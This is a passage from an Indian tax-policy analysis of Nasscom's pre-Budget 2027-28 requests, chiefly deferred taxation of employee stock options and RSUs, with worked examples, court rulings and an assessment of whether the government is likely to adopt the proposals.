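A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee a free share once certain conditions are met, usually a period of service. Because the employee pays nothing, the whole value of the share is taxable. Section 17 covers shares that an employer provides "free of cost", which seems to include RSUs, but its valuation rule refers to exercising an option, and an RSU has no option to exercise.

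RSU holders also have less control over when they owe tax. Somebody with vested options can usually wait to exercise them until they expect to find a buyer for the shares, and unlisted companies tend to time exercise to fit their listing plans, according to Legally India's *Survival of Employee Stock Options through the IPO process*. An RSU normally becomes a share as soon as it vests, and tax is due on it then. Some American start-ups avoid this by making a listing one of the vesting conditions. An Indian company could add the same condition to its plan without waiting for the Budget.

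### What Nasscom wants to change

Nasscom's request covers both stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs) in unlisted companies. According to Business Standard, tax would be due at sale, at listing or ten years after exercise, whichever comes first. The taxable amount would be the lower of the benefit at exercise and the gain the employee realises. The proposal also includes a cap per employee and safeguards against misuse, but the reports don't specify the cap or describe the safeguards.

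If the engineer's 1,000 shares are worth ₹1,010 each at exercise, the benefit is ₹10 lakh. The top income-tax rate is 30%, which Budget 2026-27 left unchanged according to TaxGuru, and the 4% cess raises it to 31.2%. At that rate the engineer would owe ₹3.12 lakh, excluding the surcharge on very high incomes.

| Sale price per share | Gain over the ₹10 paid | Tax under present law | Tax under Nasscom's proposal |
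| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ₹410 | ₹4 lakh | ₹3.12 lakh at exercise | ₹1.25 lakh at sale |
| ₹1,010 | ₹10 lakh | ₹3.12 lakh at exercise | ₹3.12 lakh at sale |
| ₹2,010 | ₹20 lakh | ₹3.12 lakh at exercise, ₹1.3 lakh at sale | ₹4.42 lakh at sale |

The last row assumes that the engineer holds the shares for more than 24 months and that any rise in their value after exercise would still count as a capital gain under the proposal. The reports don't address the second assumption.

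At ₹410 a share, the engineer makes ₹4 lakh and, under present law, pays ₹3.12 lakh of it in tax, or 78%. The engineer also has a capital loss of ₹6 lakh, but it can reduce tax only on other capital gains. A long-term loss saves at most ₹78,000, and an engineer with no other investments saves nothing.

At ₹2,010 the total tax is the same under both systems, and the engineer gains only from the delay. At 7% interest, paying ₹3.12 lakh five years later is worth about ₹90,000.

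Engineers on ordinary salaries pay less than 31.2%, but the tax bill can shock them more. Someone with a taxable income of ₹12 lakh owes no income tax under the default regime because of a rebate. A ₹10 lakh benefit from stock options would raise that person's taxable income to ₹22 lakh and their tax bill to about ₹2.6 lakh.

According to Inc42's *Will Budget 2025 Finally Bring Startup ESOP Tax Relief?*, some in the start-up industry want to go beyond a delay and have the whole gain taxed at capital gains rates. That would cut the tax on the ₹10 lakh benefit to ₹1.3 lakh. The reports of Nasscom's submission mention no such request.

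### The 2020 deferral for start-ups

Some start-up employees can already pay later, under a rule from the 2020 Budget. Indian Kanoon's *Section 289(3) in The Income Tax Act, 2025* (2025) gives the current version. The employee has to pay within 14 days of the earliest of these events:

- Sixty months pass after the end of the tax year in which the company allotted the shares.
- The employee sells the shares.
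- The employee leaves the company.

The deferral changes the date of payment but not the amount. Under Indian Kanoon's *Section 392(3) in The Income Tax Act, 2025* (2025), the start-up withholds tax at the rates for the year of allotment, and the benefit is still valued as of the day of exercise. In an example from the Income Tax Department, an employee with a salary of ₹40 lakh receives shares worth ₹90 lakh more than the employee paid for them, and defers ₹30.7 lakh of tax. If that start-up collapsed in the third year, the employee would lose the job, and the ₹30.7 lakh would therefore be due within 14 days even though the shares were worthless.

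Few companies qualify. The Income Tax Department's *Special provision in respect of specified business* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- The start-up was incorporated between 1 April 2016 and 31 March 2030.
- Its annual turnover is no more than ₹300 crore.
- Its business is innovative, or scalable with high potential to create jobs or wealth.
- It has a certificate from the Inter-Ministerial Board, a panel of officials.

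The certificate is the main obstacle. Gupta reports in *Union budget 2026* that fewer than 4,000 of more than 1.59 lakh officially recognised start-ups had one by January 2026. The Board approves start-ups for a three-year exemption from tax on profits, according to Startup India's *Income Tax Exemption Notifications*. A start-up that expects years of losses has little reason to apply for that exemption, but without the certificate its employees can't defer tax on their shares.

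Take-up has risen, but only slightly in the latest figures. Nasscom (2022) counted 635 certified start-ups in December 2022. There were 3,605 by January 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Budget 2025*, and Deccan Herald reports that the commerce ministry put the number at over 3,700 that May.

The figure of 1.59 lakh recognised start-ups was already out of date when the press used it in January 2026. Annual data in a government reply to Parliament, which the tax website TaxTMI republished, show about 1.58 lakh at the end of 2024 and 2.07 lakh a year later. The share of start-ups with a certificate was therefore below 2%, rather than the 2.5% implied by the older total.

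The government has since relaxed two rules. In March 2026 it raised the turnover limit from ₹100 crore to ₹300 crore, according to caalley's *Finance Bill 2026 cleared; limit buyback tax to domestic entities* (2026). It also now recognises "deep technology" start-ups for up to 20 years after incorporation instead of 10, TaxTMI reports. Neither change is likely to help many employees, because most start-ups were far below the old turnover limit and all of them still need the certificate. An AI company founded in 2012 could now gain recognition as a start-up, but its staff still couldn't defer the tax because the deferral excludes companies incorporated before April 2016.

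Before the 2025 Budget, Nasscom asked only that the existing tax deferral be extended to every recognised start-up, though it saw merit in going further. Nasscom (2025) then called for tax at sale. The accountancy firm EY noted that Budget 2026-27 did not address that request. The new proposal would no longer limit the deferral to start-ups, would double its length and would lower the taxable amount if the shares fall in value.

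### Ten years without a listing

Most companies never list, so the ten-year limit would matter a lot. Suppose the engineer still holds the 1,000 shares after ten years, and a merchant banker values them at ₹210 each. The engineer has sold nothing, so there is no "gain actually realised" to compare with the benefit at exercise.

If tax officers taxed the benefit at exercise, the engineer would owe ₹3.12 lakh on shares worth ₹2.1 lakh on paper. If they treated the realised gain as zero, the engineer would owe nothing and the ten-year limit would be pointless. A sensible rule would treat the year-ten value as a sale price, making the gain ₹2 lakh and the tax about ₹62,000.

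The engineer would still need cash to pay the tax. The company could help by buying back about 300 of the shares, if it had the money. In Outlook Business, Parizad Sirwalla of the accountancy firm KPMG made the same criticism of the existing deferral, saying the tax burden remains if the shares are never sold. Nasscom's limit would only postpone that problem for ten years.

RSUs need separate wording here too. Employees don't exercise them, so "ten years after exercise" has no clear meaning. Allotment would be the natural starting date.

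### When the employee leaves

Leaving the company is not one of the three events that would trigger the tax under Nasscom's proposal. This may be its most useful feature for employees, because many option plans give departing staff only a few months to exercise their options before losing them. An engineer who resigns from an uncertified start-up now needs ₹10,000 for the shares and ₹3.12 lakh for the tax, but under the proposal would need only the ₹10,000 to exercise.

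Collecting the tax would be harder. An employer can withhold tax from a current employee's salary, but not from someone who left six years ago and may now live in Singapore. The company could refuse to register a transfer of the shares until the former employee had paid. That would work when the shares are sold, but if the tax falls due because the ten-year limit has been reached, there may be no transfer to block. In 2025 Nasscom suggested restricting the wider deferral to taxpayers resident in India, but someone who lives there when they exercise their options can emigrate afterwards.

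### Listed but not yet saleable

A listing creates a market for employees' shares, but they cannot always sell immediately. India's securities regulator imposes a six-month lock-in on most shares that outside investors held before a listing, but it exempts shares from a properly disclosed employee plan. The company or its bankers may still impose their own lock-in, and staff who have seen unpublished results may have to wait until the company announces them.

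If the shares list at ₹1,010 and fall to ₹410 before the engineer can sell, a tax due on listing day would still leave the engineer with the ₹3.12 lakh bill that Nasscom wants to prevent. The government could avoid this by making the tax due on the first day employees can sell.

### What it would cost the government

Outlook Business reports that in January 2025 Ashish Aggarwal, Nasscom's head of public policy, argued for a wider deferral by saying that employees would still pay the full tax, only later. That argument doesn't apply to the new proposal, because when the shares fall to ₹410, the government collects ₹1.25 lakh instead of ₹3.12 lakh and never recovers the difference. The law would also have to cancel the ₹6 lakh capital loss, or the engineer would get relief twice for the same fall in value.

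The government could lose revenue on successful companies as well. Many employees now avoid the early tax bill by waiting to exercise until they can sell. If the engineer waited until the shares reached ₹2,010, the whole ₹20 lakh gain would count as salary, and the tax would be ₹6.24 lakh. Under the proposal, the engineer could safely exercise at ₹1,010, hold the shares for more than 24 months and pay ₹4.42 lakh. The government would collect ₹1.82 lakh less, in addition to any delay in receiving the tax.

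The reports contain no estimate of the total cost. A reliable estimate would be hard to produce because the cost depends on how many people would exercise their options earlier and how many of their companies would fail. The cap per employee would limit the cost for each person, but not how many people could defer the tax.

### How people could misuse it

The rule about the lower amount gives employees a reason to report a low sale price. An engineer could sell shares worth ₹1,010 to a brother for ₹10 and claim to have made no profit. Tax officers would need the power to use the market value instead of the reported price when the buyer is a relative or a connected company.

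A profitable unlisted company might also pay executives in shares instead of salary. If it gave a director ₹50 lakh of shares and promised to buy them back at the same price in nine years, the director would in effect receive a salary and pay no tax on it for nine years. The safeguards should exclude shares with a guaranteed buyback.

Aggarwal suggested in 2025 that plans should be uniform for all employees, so that a company could not tailor one to a few people. The United States has a more precise version of this rule. Since 2017, Section 83(i) of its tax code has allowed staff of private companies to defer income tax on options and RSUs for up to five years. The company must give such awards to at least 80% of its American employees on the same terms, though the amounts can differ. Top executives and large shareholders cannot use the deferral.

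The American rule is less generous than Nasscom's proposal in other ways. The taxable amount does not fall if the share price does, and the tax can be deferred for only five years, half as long as Nasscom proposes. But a company needs no certificate from a board of officials, and an employee can leave without triggering the tax. Like India, the United States taxes ordinary stock options at exercise and again at sale, although it taxes one favoured type of option more lightly. This weakens a common complaint about India's two-stage tax, which Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the technology company HCL, contrasts with the rules in more mature start-up markets, according to Outlook Business.

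### The employer's deduction

Nasscom's last request on employee shares is an express rule letting employers deduct the cost of options as a business expense when employees exercise them. The deduction would equal the shares' market value minus the price the employee paid, according to 林. For the engineer's shares, the deduction would be ₹10 lakh, saving a company taxed at 25.168% about ₹2.52 lakh.

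Courts already allow companies to deduct option costs. The most recent ruling is the Delhi High Court's *Pr. Commissioner Of Income Tax ... vs M/S Delhivery Pvt. Ltd* (2026), from 17 September. Tax officers had refused the logistics company Delhivery a deduction of ₹51.48 crore. The court followed its 2015 decision about Lemon Tree Hotels, which had relied on the Madras High Court's 2012 ruling about PVP Ventures. The tax department's lawyer could not dispute the point.

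So this request would mostly write existing case law into the Act. It would still be useful, because Delhivery's dispute over its 2017-18 accounts lasted until September 2026, and a high court's ruling does not bind tax officers across the country. A clear clause would settle the matter for companies that cannot afford eight years of litigation.

If the company deducts the cost at exercise, however, the government loses tax from the company up to ten years before it collects tax from the employee. If the shares then sell at ₹410, the government will have given up ₹2.52 lakh to collect ₹1.25 lakh. American law, which also allows deferral, avoids this mismatch by letting the company take the deduction only when the employee reports the income. India could do the same, though Nasscom's members would probably object. Loss-making start-ups would mind less, since they have no current tax to save.

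### Cashing out before exercise

Some companies now pay employees for their vested options without making them exercise first, often ahead of a listing. The employee receives the money and the tax bill together, so Nasscom's main complaint doesn't arise. But the law doesn't say what kind of income the payment is, and Business Standard's *ESOP tax treatment uncertain as courts differ on pre-exercise payouts* (2026) describes conflicting rulings:

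| Court | Date | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delhi High Court | May 2024 | One-off compensation to option holders is not a salary perquisite |
| Madras High Court | July 2024 | Such compensation is a salary perquisite (under appeal) |
| Karnataka High Court | June 2025 | Compensation for a fall in the value of options is not a salary perquisite |
| Income Tax Appellate Tribunal, Bangalore | July 2026 | Payment for options the company buys back is a long-term capital gain |

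The tax on a ₹10 lakh payment is ₹3.12 lakh if the payment counts as salary, but ₹1.3 lakh if it counts as a long-term capital gain. A partner at the accountancy firm Grant Thornton Bharat told Business Standard that cautious employers may treat the payment as salary when they withhold tax. The employee then has to claim the difference back and may end up in court.

The reported proposal doesn't cover these payments, but it should. If the tribunal's view prevails, employees will often do better by selling their options back to the company than by exercising them and using Nasscom's deferral. A short clause covering these payments would also require less thought from the finance ministry than a ten-year deferral.

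### Would this help India keep AI engineers?

Nasscom has argued that tax relief on shares would help start-ups compete with larger firms for talent, Gupta reports. The argument is sound, because a young AI company that cannot match the salary at an American bank's Hyderabad centre can offer shares instead, and taxing them early makes that offer less attractive. But the reports give no evidence of how many AI engineers turn down start-up jobs, or leave India, because of the tax.

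The measure would also not help most of the companies in Nasscom's AI proposal. TCS, Infosys and the other large exporters are listed, so their employees can sell shares to pay the tax. Engineers at GCCs usually get any shares from the foreign parent, which is often listed abroad. A services firm with 40 engineers and no plan to list might qualify, but its options would do little to attract engineers, however India taxes them, if nobody is likely to buy the company.

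That leaves mainly venture-funded AI start-ups, including some of the developers that the IndiaAI Mission supports. Even for them, the tax would rarely determine where an engineer works. Suppose a start-up offers ₹30 lakh a year plus the 1,000 options, and a GCC offers ₹40 lakh a year. Over four years, the GCC would pay ₹40 lakh more in salary. Nasscom's proposal would improve the start-up's offer by about ₹90,000 if the tax came five years later and the shares did well, and by nearly ₹2 lakh if they fell to ₹410.

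The tax matters more for senior engineers with large grants. The employee in the Income Tax Department's example owes ₹30.7 lakh on the shares, more than three-quarters of a year's salary, and could reasonably refuse to take that risk. A start-up building its own AI model needs a few such engineers. A low cap on the relief per employee would leave out much of their benefit, but a cap high enough to cover a ₹90 lakh benefit would also give relief to well-paid managers at unlisted companies in every industry.

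## The chances of adoption in Budget 2027-28

The government is more likely to promise the AI services scheme in the Budget speech than to fund all three years of it. In the last two Budgets, it granted Nasscom's main requests for clearer tax rules but turned down most of those to lower or defer taxes. The closest precedent for the scheme, a request for start-up grants, seems to have had no result.

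### Nasscom's last two wish lists

The table compares Nasscom's main requests with what followed. Outlook Business and Gupta report most of the requests. Most of the results come from Nasscom's own reactions: its *Union Budget 2025-26 Key highlights* (2025) and a statement reproduced in CIO&Leader's *Union Budget 2026 Signals India's Tech Moment*. A dash means coverage of that year's list does not mention the request.

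| Request | Budget 2025-26 | Budget 2026-27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wider, cheaper safe harbour | Repeat of an earlier promise | 15.5% margin, with the limit raised from ₹300 crore to ₹2,000 crore |
| Tax clarity for foreign cloud companies | — | Tax exemption to 2047 |
| A smaller deposit on disputed tax | — | Cut from 20% to 10% |
| A fund for deep-tech start-ups | Promise to explore one | — |
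| Grants for deep-tech start-ups | No matching measure | — |
| ESOP tax deferral for all recognised start-ups | Not granted | Not granted |
| Use of past losses after services firms merge | Not granted | No matching measure |
| An explicit deduction for ESOP costs | — | No matching measure |
| Larger deductions for hiring | — | Pay ceiling still ₹25,000 a month |

The new limit opens the safe harbour, a preset profit margin that tax officers accept, to larger GCCs. For example, a GCC with costs of ₹1,000 crore that charges its parent ₹1,155 crore earns a margin of 15.5%. It was too large for the old limit, so an officer could have argued for a margin of 20%, which would have added ₹45 crore to its taxable profit and about ₹11 crore to its tax bill. Under the new limit, it qualifies for automatic approval and can keep the same margin for five years, as New India Samachar's *Emerging Technologies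 and Digitalization* (2026) explains.

The government took about 18 months to make the main part of that change. It promised to expand the safe harbour in July 2024, repeated the promise in February 2025 while a committee of the tax board studied the details, and made the main reform in February 2026. The tax board can change such limits through rules without waiting for a Budget, and it had already raised the limit from ₹200 crore to ₹300 crore between the February 2025 and February 2026 Budgets.

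Nasscom got more on data centres than the clarification it had asked for. The government exempted foreign cloud companies until 31 March 2047, on conditions that the law firm CMS INDUSLAW sets out in *Union Budget 2026: Big Bets In Tech* (2026). An Indian company must own and operate the data centre, MeitY must have approved it, and the cloud company must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller. A data-centre operator in the same group as the cloud company can use a separate safe harbour of 15% on its costs.

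With the smaller deposit, a company disputing a ₹50 crore tax bill now pays ₹5 crore to hold off collection during an appeal, down from ₹10 crore. Nasscom had also wanted a cap on the deposit, but its statement on the Budget doesn't mention one.

### Do tax requests do better than spending requests?

Requests for tax certainty have done well, unlike requests for tax relief. The request for ESOP tax deferral has failed twice in a row. The 2025-26 Budget even slightly tightened the rules on merger losses, by stopping companies from restarting the eight-year limit on carrying forward old losses each time they merge.

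Another failed request from 2025 resembles part of the AI services scheme. Nasscom wanted to let IT companies in special economic zones spend certain tax-favoured reserves on cloud services and on the salaries and training of new employees. Nasscom's summary of the Budget lists no such change.

Cost probably explains the difference. A clear rule saves both officials and companies years of argument, and CMS INDUSLAW thinks the new safe harbour could remove many cases from the tax tribunal. Taxing employee shares later would cost the government revenue without saving it much work.

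The government spends heavily on technology. Budget 2025-26 provided ₹20,000 crore for private research and ₹10,000 crore for a new start-up fund. The next Budget raised the outlay for making electronic components to ₹40,000 crore and proposed a ₹10,000 crore fund to buy shares in promising small and medium firms. But most of this money is investment, loans or support for factories, and none of it pays established services firms to retrain their engineers.

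The start-up grants that Nasscom sought in 2025 are the best comparison for the AI services scheme. Nasscom asked for at least ₹2 crore to test an idea and at least ₹3 crore to test a prototype with customers, under common rules across ministries. This request was more precise than the one for the AI services scheme, for which the reports give no amounts. The request for a deep-tech fund was more successful than the one for grants, because the RDI fund's aims include setting one up.

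This evidence covers two Budgets and about a dozen requests, and a match between a request and a Budget measure does not prove that Nasscom caused the outcome. Foreign cloud companies and the parents of GCCs wanted the same tax changes. Nasscom's "key wins" for 2025-26 also include simpler rules on deducting tax from payments, which benefit businesses in every industry. An organisation that submits a long list every year will sometimes ask for things the finance ministry already intended to do.

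### How much money there is

The government is trying to reduce its fiscal deficit, the gap between its spending and its income other than borrowing. The target for FY27 is 4.3% of GDP, or ₹16.96 lakh crore, after 4.4% the year before. By the end of October, 58% of the way through the fiscal year, the deficit had reached 56.3% of the full-year target, according to IANS's *India's fiscal deficit stands at Rs 9.54 lakh crore in 7 months* (2026). The government is therefore roughly on course.

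A modest AI services scheme would barely affect these totals, so MeitY's spending record is a bigger obstacle than the national deficit. A hypothetical ₹1,000 crore a year is about 0.02% of central government spending, but nearly 5% of MeitY's current budget. The finance ministry has given MeitY only half of what it requested for the IndiaAI Mission, after the Mission underspent.

The overall limits still matter, because they make officials reluctant to start anything new. Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Express, lists the main pressures on the next Budget:

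- a pay rise for central government staff, following the Eighth Pay Commission and backdated to January 2026
- higher borrowing costs
- possible jumps in fuel and fertiliser prices

It expects capital spending, mostly on lasting assets such as roads and railways, to rise by only 4%, to ₹12.7 lakh crore.

### Rival requests

The Confederation of Indian Industry (CII), which represents companies across the economy, wants capital spending of at least 3% of GDP and a deficit of around 4%, according to Business Today's *Budget 2027* (2026). If the economy grows 10.5% before adjusting for inflation, as assumed in Free Press Journal's report, a 4% deficit would let the government borrow about ₹47,000 crore more than this year, but capital spending at 3% of GDP would cost about ₹87,000 crore more. Growth in tax revenue would have to cover the difference and the government's new pay bill, leaving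 less for other schemes.

CII also wants tax incentives for investment, research and employment. Its employment request could help Nasscom, because the finance ministry may take a larger hiring deduction more seriously if manufacturers want one too. But the request could also lead the ministry to choose a design that suits factories better than IT firms.

Other groups want large sums for their own industries. The health-care body NATHEALTH seeks a ₹1 lakh crore financing window and a ₹5,000 crore medical technology fund, according to Business Today's *Healthcare industry seeks ₹1 lakh crore financing window, tax breaks* (2026). Business Standard's *Industry seeks manufacturing finance framework, MSME mission in Budget* (2026) reports that business groups propose a dedicated institution to finance manufacturing and a programme to help small firms grow. Assocham, another national business group,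 wants production subsidies for robotics and automation equipment, according to IANS's *FM Sitharaman chairs pre-Budget consultation with employment, labour sectors* (2026).

The business chamber FICCI wants to abolish capital gains tax on listed shares held for more than three years, but Business Today reports that economists favour the present tax. According to Free Press Journal, FICCI has suggested recovering some of the lost revenue through a higher tax on share transactions. Nasscom's reported submission includes no similar proposal to pay for the ESOP and hiring changes.

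### Responses since 23 November

Press coverage of the AI services scheme up to 6 December reports only Nasscom's request. It includes no reply from the finance ministry or MeitY, and no comment from opposition parties, IT workers' unions, economists or start-up groups. Some of them may have commented elsewhere, such as on a union's website.

The nearest thing to an official reaction is the government's summary of its pre-Budget meetings, which IANS reported on 27 November. Its "key suggestions" include programmes to improve "cyber-hygiene awareness" among MSMEs and smaller financial institutions. This overlaps with Nasscom's cybersecurity request, although an awareness campaign would be cheaper and less useful than paying for someone to maintain a small firm's defences. The summary does not attribute the suggestion to anyone.

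The AI services scheme and the ESOP changes are not in that list. Their absence is only weak evidence that they will be rejected, because the statement included fewer than ten suggestions from more than 200 participants. The finance ministry's post about its meeting with the IT sector on 19 November lists the officials who attended, by position only, and mentions none of the proposals.

Ministers rarely discuss individual requests before the Budget, partly because a hint about tax can move share prices, so their silence at this stage is normal. Even the tax board's review of proposals on share sales shows only that officials are reading them.

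### A change in law, an allocation or a promise

The government could act on each request in a different way on 1 February.

| Request | What the government could do in the Budget | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher pay ceiling in Section 146 | Change one figure through the Finance Bill | Parliament's approval |
| Later tax on ESOPs | Write new clauses, or drop the certificate condition from the existing deferral | Parliament's approval, and rules on valuing shares and collecting the tax |
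| Deduction for ESOP costs | Add a short clause | Parliament's approval |
| 90-day protection for visiting GCC staff | Add a clause on when a foreign company becomes taxable | Parliament's approval, and guidance on counting days |
| AI services scheme | Allocate money to MeitY, or promise to design a scheme | Detailed approval and rules on who can apply |
| Cybersecurity support | Allocate a capped sum, or extend an existing programme | An organisation to run it, and rules for choosing firms |

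The GCC request has the best precedent, because it continues the previous Budget's work on tax certainty. The 90-day rule is still a harder decision than the safe harbour was, because the government would give up a possible claim on the foreign parent's profits.

The Section 146 change is the easiest to draft, but a ₹1 lakh ceiling would apply to every industry and its total cost would have no limit, so a smaller increase seems more likely than the full request. The government could also grant less than Nasscom wants on ESOPs by letting every recognised start-up use the existing deferral. It has declined to do even that in two successive Budgets, so the proposed ten-year deferral is unlikely.

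Cybersecurity support has two advantages. Nasscom proposed a cap, and something similar is on the government's own list of suggestions.

Nasscom asked for a "commitment to develop" the AI services scheme, so a promise would satisfy the literal request. Sitharaman could also pass the retraining part to the committee on education and employment that she announced in the last Budget. CMS INDUSLAW notes that the committee's remit covers retraining technology professionals.

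Promises of this kind can take a long time to take effect. Sitharaman announced a committee on the future of banking in February 2026. By late November the government had set it up and given it six months to report, according to Deccan Chronicle's *CII Proposes 15 Financial Sectors Reforms* (2026). Any reform will come after that. If the AI services scheme followed the same course, firms could wait more than a year to learn the rules.

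### How to tell a funded scheme from an announcement

The documents published with the Budget speech are better evidence of whether the government has adopted the scheme than the speech itself. "We will set up a scheme with an outlay of ₹3,000 crore" would be a stronger commitment than "we will work with industry to develop a scheme", but even the first sentence wouldn't show how much MeitY can spend in 2027-28.

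A funded scheme should have its own line in MeitY's demand for grants, with an amount in the column for the 2027-28 Budget estimate. The figures are in crore, so an entry of 50.00 means ₹50 crore for that year, even if the speech mentioned ₹3,000 crore over three years. An entry of 0.01 is ₹1 lakh, a token sum that ministries use to open a line in the accounts before they ask Parliament for the actual funding.

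The notes to the demand describe what the money is for. In the 2026-27 Budget, for example, the Data Protection Board's allocation rose from ₹2 crore to ₹10 crore, according to the note, to pay for salaries and other running costs. A similar note for the AI services scheme might show that its first-year money was for consultants and an office, with nothing yet for firms.

Changes to other lines in MeitY's budget would show whether the scheme's funding is new. If the scheme receives ₹500 crore and the IndiaAI Mission loses ₹500 crore, the government has moved money instead of adding any. The comparison should include this year's revised estimates, because MeitY's programmes have often received much less than their original budgets.

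The government publishes expected results for its larger schemes. A target for the number of small firms that earn their first revenue from an AI product would suggest that officials had worked out what the scheme was for, while a target for the number of people trained would suggest that it was another set of short courses.

The Finance Bill and the memorandum that explains it clause by clause will show whether the government has adopted the tax requests. A change to the hiring incentive has to amend Section 146, and the clause should give the new ceiling and the date from which it applies. If the bill doesn't change the deferral in Sections 289 and 392, start-up employees will owe tax on the same day as before, even if the finance minister praises start-ups in the Budget speech.

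If the AI services scheme gets only a sentence in the speech, the next evidence of adoption would be Cabinet approval, published guidelines or a request to Parliament for extra money during the year. The government also publishes a report with each Budget on what it has done about the previous year's announcements. Nasscom learned from the February 2025 report that the safe harbour was still with a committee.
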